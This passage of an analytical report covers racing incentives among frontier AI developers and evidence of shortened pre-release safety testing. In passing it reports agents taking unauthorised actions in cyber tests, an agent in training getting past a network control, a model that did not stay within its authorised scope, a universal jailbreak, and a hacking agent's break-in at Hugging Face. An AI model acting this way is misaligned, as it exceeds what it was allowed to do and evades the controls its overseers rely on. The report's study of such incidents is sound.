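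Liability raises k if courts make developers pay for accidents. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear who is responsible, and that a company can't pay out more than it has, so the company may give too little weight to the largest disasters. An insurer could charge more to cover a briefly tested model, so the developer would face a definite cost before release instead of an uncertain one later. But to set the price, the insurer would have to know how much risk the missing tests add. If it charged every developer the same, insurance would lower k, because the insurer would pay for the accidents.

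Harm to outsiders counts toward k only if somebody makes the developer pay for it. Suppose short testing adds a 1% chance of an accident that does 1,000 of damage, of which the developer would pay 200. The expected damage is 10, as much as the whole market is worth, but k is only 2. Against a rival that tests fully, the developer gains 1 by shortening its tests, while outsiders lose an expected 8. The victims of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were outsiders of this kind, harmed by a test that OpenAI had chosen to run.

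Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think these companies have avoided a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive, which corresponds to a high enough k in the example.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a more extreme contest, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

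- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

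The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

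s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. While s is below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the winner's safety.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of full precautions, because a more careful leader could lose to a reckless rival. For maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

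| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information both increase the danger in this model, but not in every case. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If capability matters enough, adding teams then makes the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. When enmity and μ are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

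Teams take the risk here even though the winner loses everything in a disaster, unlike in the two-developer example, where the harm falls on outsiders. The main weakness is the assumption of a single winner. Several companies sell frontier models at once, and a developer that comes second with one model can come first with the next.

### When cooperation holds

Repeated releases give developers a reason not to cut testing short. Suppose the two developers play the original game for every new model, with k = 1, and each tests fully until the other is caught shortening its tests, after which both shorten their tests for every later model. A developer that cheats gets 7 once and 4 for every later model, instead of 5 every time. It gains nothing by cheating if it values each release at least two-thirds as much as the one before. In general, the required fraction is 1 − k/3, so even a moderate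 k makes an agreement much easier to keep.

This works only if developers expect many more releases and can find out whether a rival has shortened its tests. Askell and colleagues worry about the first condition, because if progress became very fast, one release could decide the contest and leave a rival no later chance to respond.

They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, most of which correspond to numbers in the example. Developers should lose little if they test fully and a rival doesn't (a number higher than 2), and gain little by cheating (a number lower than 8). They should also share a large benefit if all cooperate and a large loss if all defect, and a higher k provides both. The remaining condition is trust. In the one-off game with k below 3, trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will test fully still earns more by cheating. Trust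 matters if the game repeats or if the chance of being found out is in the middle range.

Companies could cooperate on testing and still compete on price and quality, but their lawyers may advise against it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may discourage joint safety testing and information sharing even when the public would clearly benefit.

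### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help. In their setup, each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading AI model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

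The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace together. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two, the firms may either keep a safe pace or always race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it keeps racing to avoid a loss of about 1.5%.

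In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also hide their newest AI systems until release. A firm that secretly races for six months, with g = 0.5, builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. A long delay before the rival finds out can therefore break an agreement that would hold if each firm could see the other's progress. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

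That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually increases the danger. But their teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn, so a close rival only gives them a reason to take risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back in response to a rival's restraint. Publishing how capable an unreleased model is could therefore intensify a race if the developers have no agreement, but help enforce an agreement if they have one.

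Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition for customers and how much from developers ignoring the risk to one another. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Competition for customers explains about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

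The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as illustrations, not estimates. The more useful results are about what changes the incentive. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Delay also helps only if safety researchers learn something from it. An extra month in which they learn nothing just adds a month of exposure to the existing model, as does an extra month of testing that repeats what the testers already know.

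Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the choice between testing and speed, because their firms divide limited resources between safety and reaching AGI first. They find that dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, because its players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This is easiest to understand if each player is convinced that the other will go ahead anyway. The catastrophe would then hit both players in either case, so its size would not affect the decision.

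Researchers have also tested such races on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game by Domingos and Han in which choosing "Unsafe" always earns more in the current round, but a player who has chosen it often may lose everything at the end, including the prize. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and players don't know which round will be the last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people responded to their opponent's previous choice and chose Unsafe more often when they were behind. Players in an experiment risk far less than companies do, but the result suggests that the developer in second or third place is worth watching as closely as the leader.

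### Pressure inside a company

All these models treat a developer as one decision-maker that weighs every cost. In a real company, the person who decides how long to test may gain from an early release and lose little from an accident. That person's own k can be much lower than the company's.

Suppose a model would earn $50 million a week, and another two weeks of testing have a 2% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost the company $10 billion. The testing costs $100 million and saves $200 million on average, so the company should do it. But 98 times out of 100 it finds nothing, and the manager who insisted on it has reduced the next quarter's revenue by $100 million. In the other two cases, the company fixes the fault before it harms anyone, so the avoided loss never appears in its accounts and nobody knows for certain how bad it would have been.

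A fixed launch date makes this worse. Once the company has announced a date, booked computing power and promised the model to business partners, a delay affects many people. Testing comes near the end, so if training finishes two weeks late and the launch date stays the same, testers have only two weeks for a four-week test. This can happen without anyone deciding that safety matters less.

Pay and promotion can add to the pressure if they depend on what people release. Staff who own shares also gain when a successful launch raises the company's value. Testers get credit for fewer launches, and in-house testers ultimately work for the executives who want the model released. A tester who asks for more time and discovers no problems will find it harder to ask again.

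These pressures are common in many businesses, but there is little direct evidence of how strong they are at AI companies. Some people inside those companies also resist them. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run and staff a company care about its effect on the world, and that motives other than profit usually favour caution. If a researcher would resign over a skipped test, the company has more reason to run it. A company can also strengthen the testers' position by letting someone outside the product team decide how long the test lasts, and by rewarding testers for the quality of their work whether or not they find a problem.

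### What employees wrote in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that AI research may soon be automated and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They write that society may need to gain time, but that competition gives every company and country a strong reason not to slow down alone.

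The letter, as Willison (2026) quotes it, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't call for a pause.

Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list, has 1,134 names from the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By September the total had reached 1,386.

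The letter is good evidence that many insiders, including people who set company policy, believe competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. It is much weaker evidence about testing, because its central claim doesn't mention testing. Some signatories added comments that are more relevant. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", though he didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that all the companies were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described safety teams that have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. None of the three named a test that a company had shortened.

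The signatories had reasons to speak carefully and some reasons to blame competition. Employees who own shares could lose money if development slowed, which makes their support for the letter more credible. But they weren't defying their employers. thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Executives are also more comfortable saying that competition forces them to hurry than that they chose to. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who think government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

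The Decoder noted that the letter's signatories disagree with one another. In their comments, some say they want a negotiated slowdown soon, while others want only the option. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. They could all sign the letter because its wording was broad, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many would accept a later release date at their own company.

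### Reasons to doubt the race

The prisoner's dilemma depends on a large reward for being early. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and from how customers respond. If the early developer in the example got 5.5 and the late one 4.5, a developer would gain from short testing only if k were below 0.5. A business that can switch models in an afternoon has little reason to stay with the one that came out first. A developer may lose much less from a two-week delay than its managers fear, unless customers sign long contracts or build their software around one model.

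A reputation for safety can also be worth money, especially with banks, hospitals and governments, which have much to lose from a bad model. In the example, that reputation is part of k. It can encourage full testing only if customers can tell a deserved reputation from good publicity, which is one reason for a careful developer to want outside testers and detailed system cards.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's or a country's interest. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The table assumes that the rival's choice stays the same whatever the developer does. If the rival instead copies the developer, the developer gets 5 for full testing and 5 − k for short testing, so it never gains by cutting the test short. This objection is strong when rivals can see and respond to each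 other's choices, but weaker when a developer can shorten a test in secret.

The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. If a developer thinks its own release has a substantial chance of killing everyone, including its owners, then racing may be worse for it than losing. Developers that race anyway may think the risk is low, or believe that a rival would cause the same catastrophe. In either case, an agreement to test longer wouldn't be enough to change their beliefs about the danger.

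OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 does not fit the simplest version of the theory well. Axios summarises the industry's position as the belief that no company can risk slowing down alone, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks without an agreement binding its rivals to do the same. The break-in had just made the harm from carelessness obvious, so the pause fits a model in which k can rise suddenly. The pause also shows that a leading developer can survive a short delay, which makes "we had no choice" a poor excuse for cutting a test by a few days.

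Developers may exaggerate how close the race is, since a close race helps them raise money, hurry their staff and argue against rules that would slow them down. Exaggeration can also do unintended harm. If each developer does best by copying the other, a false rumour that one has shortened its tests can lead the other to shorten its own. The first would then shorten its tests in response, making the rumour true.

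Outsiders could check the theory's predictions if developers recorded and published the dates of their tests. The theory predicts that testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release a similar model, and that developers who have fallen behind cut more than the leader. It also predicts that testing gets longer after an accident, or after a court makes a developer pay for one. If the length of testing depended only on how dangerous the model seemed, competition would matter much less than the letter's signatories believe.

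## Have developers shortened or skipped tests?

In spring 2024, OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risk on a new model, GPT-4o, in one week. A member of the testing team later admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". This is the best-documented case of a shortened test, because someone who defended the tests confirmed how short they were. For later models, the evidence is mostly anonymous testimony and dates in system cards and outside testers' reports. The dates show that outside testers often get only days with a frontier model before its release, but not that any leading developer has released one without safety tests. However, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has documented some releases so poorly that outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested them for safety.

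### The week before GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that some OpenAI safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the work. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

The team's representative, who also spoke anonymously, said he had realised in April that time would be tight. He said the team had rehearsed the tests and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he didn't want to do it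 that way again. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

Both sides agree on the main facts but dispute whether a week of testing was enough. Rehearsals and extra evaluators can make up for some lost time, but they don't help the people who have to interpret the results. OpenAI also planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. That was a sensible precaution, but a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but not when. A result that was worrying but unclear would have been hard to resolve in the time left.

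The week covered only the formal tests for catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI, more than 70 outside experts also helped assess GPT-4o, and some had access to early versions about ten weeks before the launch. But they probed unfinished versions by hand, which doesn't replace a planned set of tests on the final model.

Two former employees made broader complaints. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. Saunders had left in February, so he was probably describing earlier work. If he was right, OpenAI had rushed safety work before GPT-4o.

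### What testers have told reporters

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to assess new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One person said those testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central. A person who was testing o3, OpenAI's upcoming model at the time, called the new schedule "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

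The detail about the two months is the most useful part of this testimony because it suggests what a shorter test could have missed. But GPT-4's testers had few ready-made tests, and by 2025 OpenAI had two more years of experience and much better software, so a week of testing could cover far more than it had in 2022. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI similarly pointed to automation in its reply. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

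Automation is a weaker answer to another complaint in the same story. OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models to find out how much more dangerous someone could make them, for instance by helping to build biological weapons. This takes custom data, outside experts and a lot of computing. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini partly supports this, since it described such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required this extra training and that it documented its methods openly. It later retrained its downloadable gpt-oss models in this way.

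A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a later version. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. An outsider could check this only by running the same tests on both versions.

In July 2026, Axios heard similar complaints from testers, apparently about more than one company. Some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they could use it. With such a cap, a tester can't make up for a short schedule by buying more computers. Suppose one tester's share allows 2 million tokens an hour. A week then provides 336 million tokens, enough for six runs at 50 million tokens each, the larger budget in AISI's cyber tests. Four weeks would be enough for 26.

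Money limits the tests too. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a testing company that was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would deliberately give a hacking agent the kind of access that had just caused the break-in at Hugging Face.

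Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks short schedules, limited access and expensive tests mostly result from companies letting testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on a company's "good side". METR acknowledges, for example, that when it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, although the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material.

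This dependence probably makes public complaints rarer. But people who think a test was too short are more likely to contact a reporter than people who had enough time. The articles also rarely include how many days each tester had with each model, so readers can't tell from the testimony alone how common the problem is.

### The dates on record

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects dates from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked and corrected parts of it. The table uses those dates and adds METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

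| Model and release date | Outside tester | Days from access to release | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About 70 (inferred) | Continued after release, until late June |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 | 6 days |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 (from the start of testing) | 8 days |
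| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Between 7 and 28 (exact release day not given) | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, limited preview on 26 June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Of the releases with exact or inferred figures, only GPT-4o and GPT-5 had that much time between access and release. METR confirms that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its work took three weeks.

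But the table doesn't show testing time falling steadily. METR had six days for o1-preview in September 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For o3 and the smaller o4-mini, it had 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks by its own account. It then spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. So METR's time with OpenAI's models was getting longer at about the time the Financial Times reported that testing time was getting shorter. Both may be true, since OpenAI could have given METR weeks with o3 and other testers only days. Some people did have their testing time cut "from months to days", but not everyone who tested o3 did.

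Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, on what Anthropic called "fairly short notice". The institute got eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and only three working days for Claude Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 also provides the clearest example of a test that didn't happen. Apollo Research received a first version 12 days before release and a second version two days later, and had less time to test than those dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because the new experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card and released the model anyway. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in comments that thezvi reprints, praised the disclosure but criticised Anthropic for leaving testers no time for meaningful tests. Both judgements seem fair, though a company that had never involved Apollo would have avoided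 the embarrassment.

The table includes only releases for which somebody published some dates, so the most secretive developers are missing. Testers with access may not work on the model every day, and the version they test may differ from the one the public gets. The table also excludes the developer's own tests, which can last much longer.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found some recent improvement in the time testers get and in their access to models' reasoning, but access remained inconsistent, and testers still often had days rather than weeks. Most could send a model prompts and read its answers but couldn't examine its internal workings. More time makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also makes them less likely to report one that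 isn't there, so developers stand to gain from longer tests too.

### Faster tests and thinner tests

A test can be shorter without being worse if the developer finishes the same tasks, runs and checks in less time. It can also be shorter because some of them were left out, and the number of days doesn't show which happened. OpenAI seems to have shortened GPT-4o's formal tests mostly by working faster, since it paid for extra evaluators and prepared in advance, though its advisers also had less time for analysis. Its tests in 2025 were less thorough because they left out specially trained versions of its models.

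Apollo couldn't have sped up some of its work on Opus 4.6, because that work would have required inventing new experiments. To judge whether a short test was good enough, outsiders would need to know which tests the developer planned, which it dropped, how many runs it made, and whether it tested again after its last change to the model. Developers publish some of this information, but rarely the original plan.

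### Missing reports

A missing system card is evidence only that a developer didn't publish its tests, though people often treat it as proof that the developer skipped them. Three cases from 2025 illustrate the difference.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report. According to AllSides (2025), a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so didn't need one. OpenAI later published safety scores for it. VentureBeat reports that the model scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, below o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. OpenAI did therefore test GPT-4.1, but it may not have run every test before the release. Its reason for not publishing a report is plausible for a modest update, but would also be convenient for a company in a hurry, because the developer decides which models count as frontier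 models.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out some time after the model. Until then, people who wanted to use the model couldn't check how Google had tested it. But the delay isn't evidence that Google skipped tests.

It is harder to judge whether xAI skipped tests. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasts the July release with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Futurism reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, argued that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models before release and documented the results, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the claim that xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities was false. Futurism also reports an anonymous researcher's finding that Grok 4 seemed to have no meaningful safeguards.

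These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, as Hendrycks suggests xAI did, and still do little to stop the released model from helping. Marks and Hendrycks both had an interest in how people saw xAI, and xAI published no results at the release, so nobody outside the company could tell how good its tests were.

Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 without a model card. This is a weak source for a serious charge, and it too concerns a missing document. If the report is accurate, the criticism of Grok 4 had not changed the company's practice a year later.

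### A retest and a tester left out in 2026

OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-5.5 early enough to find a serious problem, but not early enough to confirm that it was fixed. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards, had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test that version.

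Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, objected that the public had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe. He was careful not to claim that it was dangerous. This framing seems right. Experts had needed only six hours, so an independent check of the repair was important. It isn't clear whether a lack of time or some other problem prevented the second test.

On 1 September that year, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason. British officials feared that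 American companies were becoming protectionist.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the UK institute, which had a good record of finding problems. A few weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, the model's predecessor. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5 even though it restricted that model to selected American organisations. The restriction therefore doesn't explain why the institute didn't test Mythos 5.1.

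The published facts fit several explanations. One is that Anthropic was in a hurry. Another is that it had just paused some external cyber tests because of incidents like the institute's own, and didn't want to put a new model into that kind of test yet. Anthropic might also have been under pressure from the American government, or have disagreed with the institute about terms.

The missing test affected more than a few vetted customers, because Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the public, is the same underlying model with stronger restrictions. The institute could test Fable 5.1 after its release, but it would learn less with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues also note that a public model's usage limits may prevent testers from running enough tests.

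### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

Developers also accepted several delays in 2026, including OpenAI's slowdown in August. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network control, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

OpenAI also restored only limited internal access to a research model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI concluded from this experience that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. Tests for shorter tasks may miss unwanted actions that appear only when a model works for a long time. Running the old tests for longer wouldn't have solved that problem, so OpenAI also needed to monitor the model and have a way to stop it.

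The most important counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI's tests were not just for show, because it gave up a planned product over a bad result while its rivals were still selling theirs.

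Mark Zuckerberg likewise said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. The delay is still evidence that companies don't always release models as soon as they can.

Anthropic's pause is harder to classify. The company stopped its cyber tests in July and later paused some external cyber evaluations while it improved containment and monitoring. Those decisions were cautious, but they also meant less testing. The same is true of the testing that OpenAI stopped in September. A developer that halts unsafe tests learns less about its next model before the public gets it, unless it also delays the release.

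The US government forced other delays. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company limited GPT-5.6's launch to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the group was about 20 government-approved organisations. About two weeks earlier, the government had also forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers. It then let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days later.

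OpenAI had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards and promised to continue testing during the preview. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government had held back two rivals within weeks of each other, which hurt each of them less than slowing down alone would have. These delays are therefore poor evidence of what either company would choose to do on its own.

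The voluntary pauses are better evidence, but most followed a problem that was already obvious. They show that developers can stop when they know something is wrong, whereas shortening a test makes them less likely to find out in the first place.

### Was competition the cause?

People who have worked at these companies often blame competition. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), a weaker summary of the same story, mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said that no AI company would choose its current safety practices if competitors weren't close behind.

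Adler also described a motive other than profit. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may fear that if it falls behind, it will lose influence over how others develop AI. It can then justify a shorter test as the responsible choice. The pressure is harder to resist because staff who care about safety may accept the argument too. But Adler was explaining safety practices in general and did not identify a test that a company had cut for this reason.

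The dates only partly fit the theory. Grok 4.5 launched without a model card on the day GPT-5.6 became generally available, as one would expect from a developer trying to catch up. But Grok 4 had also launched without one a year earlier, so this may be the company's usual practice. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI began to release Astra. AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1, and Apollo had only three days with Astra. That looks like haste by both companies, though AISI did test Astra, and OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its safeguards.

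METR's longest published testing period at OpenAI was for GPT-5, even though the company faced all the rivals that the Financial Times's sources had named four months earlier. Competition may have affected how long OpenAI was willing to wait, but it can't have been the only influence on how many days METR had. A tester's time also depends on when training finishes, how early the company prepares access, and whether its staff are free to help.

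According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer has to assign employees to oversee a longer evaluation, and deeper access increases the risk that trade secrets leak. They also mention that longer tests could interfere with release schedules. Of these problems, interference with release schedules depends most directly on competition.

The record shows that a launch date compressed GPT-4o's tests, since both OpenAI's critics and the team's own representative described a tight schedule. It is unclear why OpenAI's leaders chose that date or refused to move it. They may have been worried about a rival, wanted to keep a promise to customers, or been confident that the model would pass. No published document shows a developer deciding to cut a particular test because of a particular competitor. Most of the people who could confirm such a decision still work for the companies or depend on them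 for access to the next model.

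## What obliges a developer to test, and can the duty be waived?

As of December 2026, no American law required a developer to test a frontier model for a minimum number of days before releasing it. Companies had promised tests in their own policies, the White House had set up a voluntary review, and a few states had made developers publish what they do. European Union law required tests but gave developers a lot of freedom in how to carry them out.

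These duties differ in who must test, before what event, and for how long, and in who sees the result and what happens if it is bad. If a duty is vague on any of these points, a developer can do less without violating it.

### What the companies promise themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for tests, so a one-week schedule like GPT-4o's wouldn't violate it. The company also judges its own results under the framework.

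The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause covers safeguards, not capability tests, so OpenAI would still have to find out what its model can do. The argument for the clause is that attackers go where protection is weakest. Suppose a rival's filters stop 50% of attempts to get help with an attack and OpenAI's stop 95%. Most attackers would use the rival's model, and OpenAI's extra strictness would mainly inconvenience honest customers. But some attackers would fail with the rival's model and try OpenAI's next, and the two models may be good at different things. Filters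 that stopped 55% would also meet the condition of being stronger than the rival's, so the main protection would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. That judgement would be hard to check because developers have no common scale for comparing safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if a model became too dangerous for the protections it had ready, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that when careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and Risk Reports, which give outsiders more to examine.

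One objection is that a developer rarely has a significant lead when competition is fierce, so the promise lapses when it is most needed. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which the leader also takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and they treated this as the source of the danger. In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was weaker than it looked, because the company could rewrite it at any time and eventually did. A weaker promise may be more valuable if the company will keep it.

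### The pledges of September 2026

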